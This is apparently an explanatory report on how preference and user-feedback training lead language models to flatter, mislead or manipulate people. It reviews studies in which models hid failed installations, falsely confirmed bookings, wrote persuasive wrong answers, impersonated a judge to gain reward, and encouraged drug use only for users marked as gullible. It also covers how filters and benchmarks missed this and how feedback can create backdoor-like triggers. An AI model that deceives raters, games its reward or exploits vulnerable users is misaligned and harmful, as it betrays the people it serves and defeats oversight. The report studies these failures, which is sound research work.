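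This doesn't rule out human ratings as a cause. Much of the supervised fine-tuning data came from more advanced models trained on preferences, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that sycophancy may have entered that way. The theorem also predicts small increases for a model that already agrees most of the time. With a reward gap of 1 and a strength of 1, a model that starts out agreeing 92% of the time rises by 5 percentage points, compared with 24 for one that starts at 30%.

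Preference training sometimes clearly increases sycophancy, but biased ratings aren't always the cause. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the model OLMo 3 by objecting to its correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Yet the preferred replies in its training data agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred 11% of the time.

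Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that had written the replies. In about half of the pairs, the preferred reply came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model that was far less sycophantic. The trained model picked up the large model's sycophancy from this contrast, even though hardly any individual reply showed it. Training on only these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected replies reduced it to 0.6%. A developer who checked this data for flattery, or replaced its raters with less biased ones, would have missed the cause.

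Sycophancy can also increase without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

### Do these tests measure flattery?

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that none of the studies measured how people perceive the replies. "Sycophancy" implies an attempt to win someone's favour, but counting changed answers doesn't distinguish this from ordinary confusion or from adapting to the user. Batzner and colleagues recommend calling the behaviour "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" unless researchers have measured people's perceptions.

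This criticism matters least for factual questions, where giving up a correct answer is a fault whatever the user thinks of it. It matters more for praise and personal advice, because the same reply may seem kind to one person and servile to another. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o make that judgment for their advice test. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites experiments in which participants rated sycophantic models as less biased, so asking users instead may miss flattery that agrees with what they already think.

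## What happens when people rate work they cannot check?

A rater who prefers accuracy to flattery will still reward a false answer if nothing the rater can see shows that it is false. The mistake may be in a file the rater never opened, or the harm may come a month after the rating. Less biased raters wouldn't solve this, because they too can judge only what they see. People who ask ChatGPT to search the web often don't see the pages it read, but they can still click thumbs-up. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a booking assistant learned to say that a failed booking had gone through.

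### When the rater sees only a log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns under partial observability, which means that the rater sees only part of what happened. In their model, an assistant runs commands on a user's computer and the rater reads a log. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and values the log accordingly:

apparent value = sum over possible histories h of B(h | log) × G(h)

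Here G(h) is the true value of a history h, and B(h | log) is the probability the rater assigns to that history after reading the log. The rater then compares logs using the Bradley-Terry formula. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so its reward model learns the apparent value, and training maximises that value.

Suppose an assistant tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10 to the user, a failure with an error message is worth −5, and a failure with the error hidden is worth −10, because the user doesn't know anything needs fixing. On average, installing normally is worth 2.5 and installing with errors hidden is worth 0.

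A hidden failure and a skipped installation both leave an empty log, and skipping is worth 0. If the rater thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of being a hidden failure, the rater values it at −2. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4, so training favours it over installing normally unless the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 50%.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that, compared with a reference policy, the system looks better and the rater overestimates its work by more. In the example, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 4.

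The opposite problem is overjustification, in which a system corrects the rater's underestimate of its work but does worse work as a result. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much they did and has no time left to plan what to do next.

Suppose an installation succeeds nine times in ten. A success leaves an empty log and is worth 10, while a failure records an error and is worth 0. The assistant can also print every step, but reading the long log lowers the value of a success to 7. A trusting rater thinks there is a 90% chance that an empty log means success, while a wary rater thinks the chance is 50%.

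| Option | True value | Apparent value to a trusting rater | Apparent value to a wary rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with a short log | 9 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Install with a long log | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 9 | 5 |

The trusting rater rewards skipping the installation, while the wary rater rewards the long log. Raters never prefer the short log, however much they trust the AI, because skipping the installation leaves the same empty log with no risk of an error.

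Lang and colleagues proved that this pattern is general, provided the same history always produces the same log. Suppose the policy that scores highest under RLHF looks better than the best policy but is actually worse. Apparent value minus true value is then larger for the RLHF policy than for the best one. That difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the RLHF policy must have a higher overestimate (deceptive inflation), a lower underestimate (overjustification) or both.

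A rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaved would not be fooled, because if the assistant always hides errors, an empty log can only mean failure. But raters don't know this, and the policy keeps changing during training. A developer could instead build the rater's limited view into the reward model. In four toy tests where ordinary RLHF failed, this method produced the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The method also requires the developer to know what each rater believes. Even then, a successful installation may leave the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. In that case, the developer could not learn how much the user minds the suppression, however many comparisons raters made.

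### Do models learn to mislead human evaluators?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people. One model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote Python programs. Both were small open models with about 7 billion parameters.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model with one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model if its program passed the problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on a few simple tests.

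The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
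|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Those checking programs spent slightly longer on the new ones (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard.

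The reading model had invented evidence before RLHF, but afterward its inventions, including made-up statistics, were more convincing. It also picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and it stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators resorted to running their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One such program passed 26.8% of the full test set, while the earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

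When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious flaw in the code for the reading experiments, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the model saw only the first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of stories that average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw none of the story. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, training could reward almost nothing except persuasive writing.

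Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, the newer Llama 3.1 model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original. They attribute the reward hacking in this setting entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up test doesn't support that. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall, so they no longer counted the result as reward hacking. The newer model or the reasoning must therefore matter too. They also didn't repeat the human evaluation, and a model can become more persuasive even if its accuracy doesn't change.

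*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text, and that training software commonly cuts off long inputs. The first point is reasonable, but it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer. The reading results show what can happen when neither that model nor the reward model sees the story, and are much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming result has held up better. Training also cut off the text of about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

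Newer models can also learn to fool a judge that sees all the information. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which saw each question and the full solution but could solve only about two thirds of the problems itself. Reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or another reviewer. A person would probably notice that trick, so the experiment is better evidence for the general mechanism than for Wen and colleagues' findings about people. Showing the judge two solutions to compare, as RLHF usually does, made the reward hacking start sooner.

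### Rating after the consequences

Some answers are hard to judge because their consequences haven't happened yet. Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and a shop's chatbot falsely says that a certain model has 8K. Right after the chat, the customer might rate the false answer 5 out of 5 and an honest "no" 3 out of 5. After the television arrives, the customer might give the false answer 1 and the honest one still 3. Asking for the rating later changes which answer scores higher, even though the customer's standards haven't changed.

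*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a training method called hindsight feedback. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could hurt people, so the method uses simulated ones. A language model plays the customer and decides what to buy, learns whether the product meets the requirement, and only then compares the chatbots' service. A chatbot can influence an immediate rating by distorting the customer's prediction of how the purchase will turn out, but what it says doesn't change the simulated outcome of a given purchase.

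They trained one version of Llama 3 on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, then tested both on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. A decision scored −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
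|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at ratings given straight after the chat would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. Customers' decisions improved greatly, but the task suited the method well because each product had a short list of features and a purchase either met the requirement or didn't. In addition, people tested only the finished chatbots. A language model supplied all the ratings used in training, including the immediate ones that led to deception.

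A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined whether training on immediate ratings had confused the chatbot about the facts or made it indifferent to them. The term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for truth. After the training, the share of replies claiming that a product had a feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the chatbot had no information about the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when its information showed that the feature was missing.

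To separate claims from beliefs, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same features and used the probability it gave each answer as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between those beliefs and what the chatbot told customers. An index of 0 means that claims track beliefs perfectly, and 1 means that they are unrelated. A chatbot that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, so the index measures indifference to truth and not lying. It rose by 0.285 after training, which suggests that the chatbot still had much of the information and had stopped reporting it.

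Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, also became more harmful. A rater who checked each sentence would find nothing false. Before training on immediate ratings, paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the value of the customer's decision, and afterwards with a drop of 0.89. These results come from shopping tasks in which overclaiming was strongly rewarded. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the four kinds of bullshit measured became only about 8 to 10 percentage points more common. A language model labelled the replies, and people often disagreed with one another when judging the same ones.

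Hindsight feedback is only as reliable as its simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation, because its words can't affect the simulator's errors. But the chatbot can still learn in training to exploit errors the simulator already makes. In the television example, suppose the simulator wrongly reports 8K with probability e. A false claim gets an average reward of 5e + 1 × (1 − e) = 1 + 4e, and honesty gets 3, so lying earns a higher reward if e is above 0.5. Even if the simulator's average error rate is well below 0.5, lying can still earn a higher reward for a kind of product that the simulator nearly always gets wrong.

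Slow harms are harder to catch with simulated hindsight. If the simulation ends when the television arrives, it can't show whether a customer who relies on the chatbot for years loses the ability to compare products. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of consequences. Hindsight corrects a customer's false expectations, but it doesn't correct preferences that the chatbot has changed.

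### Can AI assistance let raters see more?

A developer could also give raters more time, full logs and AI tools that look for mistakes. Full logs would fix the installation examples, because the rater would see the hidden error or notice that the program was missing. Cases are harder when the evidence is available but takes too much time or skill to check.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested AI help for raters judging whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the evidence the AI had found raised it to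 91.3%.

Showing people the AI's verdict and confidence along with the evidence made them rely on the AI too much. As raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. So AI assistance can improve ratings, but developers have to keep testing whether it still does.

Kenton and colleagues instead trained the AI helper alongside the model it was checking. In their debate method, a critic points out flaws in each solution before the judge decides, and the critic gets more reward the less the judge believes the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with training on the correct answers. It then stayed near its peak, whereas the other model's accuracy had declined. This stability matters more than the peak itself because a developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to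 stop training.

But the critic also earns its reward by persuading the judge. Without a word limit, it learned to win almost every time by writing at length, which the judge favoured. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had little lasting effect, because it learned from the reward to attack them anyway. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the first model reply to the critic made the judge more reliable, although the replies introduced their own capital letters and accusations. These experiments all used maths problems with definite answers, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect on subjective questions.

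## Can a model learn to manipulate only vulnerable users?

A model in training usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so training can reward only the tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot that learns from its own users' clicks often has this information, from what users write or from notes saved in earlier conversations. It can learn to flatter or mislead only the people who reward it for this, while giving everyone else good answers. Williams and colleagues showed this with a simulated therapy chatbot, in the same experiments as the booking assistant that lied about failed bookings.

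### Four simulated services

In the therapy setting, users describe a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft. In the booking setting, the assistant tries to reserve a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket, but the attempt always fails, with an error message that the user can't see. In the advice setting, users are unsure whether to do something risky, such as taking up smoking or skipping medication. In the politics setting, users ask leading questions from a liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right point of view. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 different openings, so the model never trained on the same one twice.

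Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Its instructions determined what the users liked. For example, a therapy user with a spending problem wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and booking users disliked errors. In the advice setting, a model also estimated how likely the user was to go ahead after reading the reply. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which tended to raise their later ratings.

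In each round of training, the current model held thousands of new conversations. The highest-rated one-sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated one-sixteenth as thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely. KTO suits this kind of feedback because it doesn't need two rated replies to the same prompt. Training continued until ratings stopped rising. Another method, which only trained the model to imitate the best conversations, gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

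The table shows what the main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, learned when every user rewarded harmful replies.

| Setting | What the model learned | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | To encourage drug use, theft, violence and other harmful behaviour | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking | To claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or hide the error in other ways | 2.9 | 8.3 |
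| Advice | To leave out the risks so that users went ahead | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Politics | To agree strongly with users, even on extreme views | 6.8 | 9.6 |

Before training, the model had behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Afterwards, it told a chef who had survived an overdose that taking a small dose of heroin before a food critic's visit was a great idea. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of anti-rejection medication probably wouldn't matter much. In one booking conversation, the error message included an instruction not to give false information, but the model still said it had reserved a table.

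These settings reward different kinds of behaviour. The therapy and politics users have fixed preferences, and the model gets its reward by giving them what they already want, which is an extreme form of sycophancy. The booking assistant gets its reward by taking advantage of what users can't see. Only the advice setting clearly contains an influence incentive, because the model gets higher ratings by changing what the user does. Williams and colleagues call all of these behaviours "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering", a term they think fits deeper and more lasting changes to users' preferences.

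### Targeting 2% of users

Not everyone in a therapy-like conversation wants encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that supported the harmful behaviour, and the others gave high ratings to replies that discouraged it. Each conversation began with notes about the user, which described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

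Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to treat the other 98% properly. One test used two versions of a restaurant owner who wanted to stop shouting at his staff and wife. When the notes described him as open to feedback, the model offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When they described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, it told him to shout more often.

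The average ratings show why training favours this split.

| Model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained only on gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

If 2% of users are gameable, a model that encourages everyone's harmful behaviour gets an average rating of 0.02 × 8.61 + 0.98 × 1.42 = 1.56. The original model gets 6.74, and a model that targets only gameable users gets 7.13. Harming those users adds only about 0.04 points to the targeted model's average, so a developer watching overall satisfaction would hardly notice it. But training compares individual conversations, and the model loses nothing with other users as long as it can tell the groups apart.

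The model trained with 2% gameable users got 6.50 from them, well below 8.61, so it may have validated them less fully. But in their own summary, Williams and colleagues report that the amount of harmful behaviour these users received barely changed with their share of the population.

### How clear does the cue have to be?

One objection is that the notes gave the answer away by describing some users as gullible. Williams and colleagues point out that these users weren't gullible in how they rated replies, since they consistently rewarded support for what they already wanted to do. The description only had to mark them out. They also ran four more experiments, with half the users gameable in each:

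- Favourite colour: the notes mentioned red things for gameable users, such as a lucky armband, and blue things for the others. The model learned to target the first group faster than when the notes described gullibility, perhaps because a warning that someone is gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful.
- Clear messages: there were no notes, but gameable users' opening messages were noticeably different. The model again learned faster.
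- Subtle messages: the openings differed only slightly. The model struggled to separate the groups from one message but did better after seeing a second.
- Identical openings: only the user's reply during the conversation could reveal the group. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

The last result means that targeting can also harm people who would have rewarded honest advice, when the model mistakes them for someone else.

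The ratings in the table allow a rough estimate of how sure the model has to be that a user is gameable before a harmful reply earns more than an ordinary one. If q is the probability that the user is gameable, a harmful reply earns 8.61q + 1.42(1 − q) on average and an ordinary one earns 4.30q + 6.79(1 − q), so the harmful reply earns more when q is above about 0.55. If half of all users are gameable, a cue needs to be only 1.25 times as common among them as among other users to raise q above that threshold. If 2% are gameable, it has to be about 60 times as common. The notes in the 2% experiment were clear enough to meet this requirement, but the experiments with subtle cues don't show that a model could use such cues to pick out a 2% minority.

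Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share of the data. A language model can learn about Paris without Paris making up 5% of its training data. By this reasoning, a service that collects a hundred times as much feedback could learn to target a group a hundredth of the size. This is plausible when a clear cue marks the group. If the cue is ambiguous, the share still matters, because most people who show it will belong to the majority.

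### Similarity to a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular cue. Researchers usually study backdoors that attackers plant by tampering with training data, but here ordinary feedback produced one. A version of the model trained with 10% gameable users advised strongly against methamphetamine when a user who had never tried it asked about using it. When two lines of notes added that the user depended on the chatbot and took its words as absolute truth, the model recommended the drug.

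Williams and colleagues describe personalisation and backdoors as "two sides of the same coin". In both cases, training makes the model's behaviour depend on details of the input, and a developer who tests the model without those details won't see the change. They suggest that if a deployed chatbot remembers its users, users' feedback could create this kind of dependence on their own profile, deliberately or by accident, but they didn't test this with a real product.

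### Adding safety data

Williams and colleagues found that mixing safety training into training on user feedback did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They used examples from two public datasets designed to make models more helpful and less harmful, and the effect was small even when these made up 75% of the training data. This is likely because the two kinds of training didn't conflict. The model could learn to refuse harmful requests like those in the safety data and still encourage the simulated users, whose conversations looked different.

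### Filtering the feedback

Williams and colleagues also tried filtering out conversations in which a user gave a thumbs-up to an obviously harmful reply, using GPT-4o-mini as the filter. This often reduced harm, but none of the five versions they tried solved the problem, and none was clearly the best. One version used a general instruction to spot harmful replies, and another used a long list of principles. A third, stricter version scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2, which was roughly the model's level in the therapy setting before training. The fourth used the rejected replies as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them, and the fifth combined this with the five-point scale.

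In the therapy and politics settings, the filter flagged most of the harmful replies, but the model learned to produce them anyway. To see how this could happen, suppose the filter removes every reply with a harm score above 2. Of the remaining replies, users prefer those that score close to 2, which validate them a little more. Training therefore makes the model more validating, and the data contains nothing to teach it where to stop. In the next round, the model writes some replies that score 3 or 4. The filter discards them, but that doesn't make the model less likely to write more like them. In the therapy setting, the filter was rejecting almost all conversations by the end of training.

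If this explanation is right, removing every harmful example from a dataset isn't enough. A developer would also have to check that raters don't consistently prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable replies, which is much harder. Filtering replies before they reach users would have worked better in these two settings, because the filter could detect most of the harmful ones.

Filtering failed differently in the booking setting. The filter had access to the failed booking attempts, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. The assistant stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded, but learned to talk users out of booking. One user wanted two tickets for *Swan Lake* and had mentioned that it might be a bit slow. When the ticket system failed, the assistant said the ballet's slower pace "might not be for everyone" and offered to look for something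 more exciting, without mentioning the failure.

This behaviour is harder to detect than the lie it replaced. Someone with a false booking will probably find out at the theatre, but someone who decides not to go may never learn that the system was down. The filter also missed much of the harmful behaviour in the advice setting, where the model often encouraged users by leaving out risks.

### What standard tests missed

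Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through three public tests. Two, from Sharma and colleagues, measured how far a user's opinion sways a model's answers and feedback. The third measured how often a model produced at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts to complete a sentence. Higher scores are worse.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
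| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The tests showed some worsening in the politics model and in the therapy model trained only on gameable users. The booking model, which lied about reservations, scored the same as before, and the advice model scored better. The model that targeted 2% of users did not score worse either, because the test prompts contained no notes about the user. With safety data added, the therapy model scored better on all three tests than the original model, but it was still harmful in the therapy setting. A developer who relied on these scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

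One remedy would be to repeat the tests with the notes included. Williams and colleagues expected this to raise the scores greatly, and thought a company could afford to run such tests regularly on all its users' saved notes. The tests would probably find only some of the harmful behaviour, because they can miss subtle manipulation. Long conversations can also reveal as much about a person as saved notes do, and testing a model on all of them would cost more.

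### Reasoning that justifies what earned reward

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this may not help them notice that their advice is harmful. Williams and colleagues gave a trained therapy model a private scratchpad, which it had never used in training, and compared its reasoning about the same user when it was given different notes about him. The user was a restaurant owner three days into giving up methamphetamine. When the notes described him as independent, the model planned to warn him about relapsing. When they described him as dependent on the chatbot, it reasoned that he needed the drug to keep his job and that validating his beliefs would "keep him coming back to therapy".

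In its scratchpad, the model occasionally wrote openly about exploiting a user, but far more often it presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model usually recommended it anyway, and in one scratchpad it dismissed the doctors as wrong. It advised against the drug once in 20 attempts, and that was the only case in the analysis in which reasoning led the model away from harmful advice.

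This pattern has been called RL-induced motivated reasoning (RL is short for reinforcement learning). In people, motivated reasoning means building a case for a conclusion one already favours. The term describes the written reasoning well, but that text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The model was also instructed to explain repeatedly in the scratchpad why it had its goals, until it reached the root of its motivation, which could have led it to invent a motive. The scratchpads are therefore weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone, and stronger evidence that its explanations can't be trusted to reveal what it learned.

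Howe and Carroll (2025) measured the effect more systematically in a follow-up, *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They trained the same type of model with a similar method, but had it write out its reasoning during training. One task rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. The other four rewarded it for recommending a particular kind of choice, such as a safe option over a risky one or a small payment now over a larger one later. They then gave each model written principles that favoured the opposite behaviour.

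Over ten rounds of training, the models in all five tasks followed the principles less and wrote more reasoning that twisted them or played them down. The effect therefore isn't limited to safety topics or to rewards from users. An AI judge scored the reasoning on a five-point scale, and its scores were within a point of one researcher's independent scores on 46 of 50 examples. The reasoning also led a small monitoring model to approve some answers it had correctly rejected when it saw them alone.

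The test's design may have made the effect look more regular than it is. In the four tasks about choices, Howe and Carroll instructed the model to state the answer it believed was correct before going through the principles, which encourages it to justify that answer afterwards. When they removed this step, motivated reasoning usually still increased with training, but less smoothly.

### How far do the simulations apply to real users?

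The experiments on user feedback used only simulated users. Williams and colleagues reply that collecting new feedback from real users after every round would be costly, and perhaps unethical when the advice concerns drugs or violence. They also argue that their simulated users needn't be typical, because the 2% result means that harmful targeting could emerge even if only a small minority of users rewards harmful replies, as some people plausibly do.

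This is a good reply to the objection that most people wouldn't reward such advice. It is a less convincing reply to the concern that the feedback was unrealistically clean. The simulated users rated every conversation and were instructed to have consistent preferences, while real users rate few messages, for many different reasons. Williams and colleagues had first tried asking the simulated users for occasional thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, but the language models playing them followed that instruction very badly. Nobody knows how much noise and missing feedback would weaken the targeting. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that booking tools don't always fail and that risky decisions aren't always enjoyable.

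As evidence from people, they cite experiments in which Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. They consider those results conservative, since a model should find it easier to game users it has information about than unknown raters. But the evaluators were judging whether answers were correct, and the experiments didn't test whether a model would single out some of them. Part of that evidence has also turned out to be weak because text was missing from the reading experiments.

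The models were small compared with commercial chatbots. Harmful behaviour also emerged in three Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, even with less tuning of the training, so it isn't specific to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Much larger models could show more or less of this behaviour. A more capable model should be better at working out which users will reward which responses, but its initial safety training may also be harder to undo.

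Theory suggests that rewarding longer conversations should increase the reward for some kinds of manipulation, but Williams and colleagues saw no significant increase in harm when they trained on conversations of up to ten turns instead of one or two. They attribute this to their training method, which became unstable at that length. If they are right, a model trained with a better method might still learn slower strategies, such as making a user dependent over many turns.

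## What happened when chatbots were trained or selected on real users' reactions?

Williams and colleagues had to simulate their users, but companies can train and test chatbots on real ones. There are detailed accounts of three cases, at Chai Research, OpenAI and Meta. In each case the company's chosen signals improved, at least for a while, but none of the accounts includes a measure of whether the changes left users better off.

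### Chai: rewarding replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these characters more engaging. The company started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels, because fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. It then used a small reward model to choose among four candidate replies (best-of-N selection), which left the chatbot itself unchanged.

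The reward model learned from the app's logs. One version predicted whether the user would send another message, and another predicted whether the user would accept the reply or press a button to get a different one.

Under the first of these labels, the last reply in every conversation counts as a failure, whatever the user's reason for stopping. A reply that wished someone goodnight gets the same label as one that bored them, and an insult that provoked an angry answer counts as a success. The reward therefore favours anything that makes it harder for the user to leave, as well as good conversation.

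Irvine and colleagues gave groups of new users different versions of a chatbot for thirty days and compared them with a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

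These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 users would have been active on day 30 without the reward model, the last version would have kept 13.

The reward that lengthened conversations most increased user retention least. Asking for a new reply is a fairly direct complaint about quality, and users may return to a chatbot that avoids such complaints even if each chat is short. So a company that wants users to stay for months has some commercial reason not to prolong every conversation. The abstract obscures the difference between the rewards by saying that a 70% increase in conversation length "translates to" the 30% rise in retention, when conversations in the group with that rise were only 16.8% longer.

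The advantage over the ordinary chatbot kept growing through the month, so novelty probably doesn't explain it. But people return out of habit or loneliness as well as satisfaction. Irvine and colleagues judged their chatbots by conversation length, retries, star ratings and retention, which can't distinguish between these reasons. They treated engagement as the purpose of a social chatbot.

### OpenAI: the update that flattered people

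On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively and, according to the company, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

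OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

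A calculation shows how harmless-looking changes could combine in this way. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4 points. If the two replies were equally likely before optimisation and the strength of optimisation (1/β) is 5, the model flatters the user 0.7% of the time with none of the changes, 5% with one, 27% with two and 73% with all three. Someone who tested each change separately would see flattery only 5% of the time.

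These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its weights. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the explanation directly. The explanation is still plausible because it fits the theorem on how RLHF amplifies a bias in ratings, and OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies.

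A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That would help with flattery that people enjoy once and then tire of. But a reward that adds up approval over months also favours making users dependent, so the plan is safe only if "satisfaction" means something other than continued approval or use.

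#### How the update got through testing

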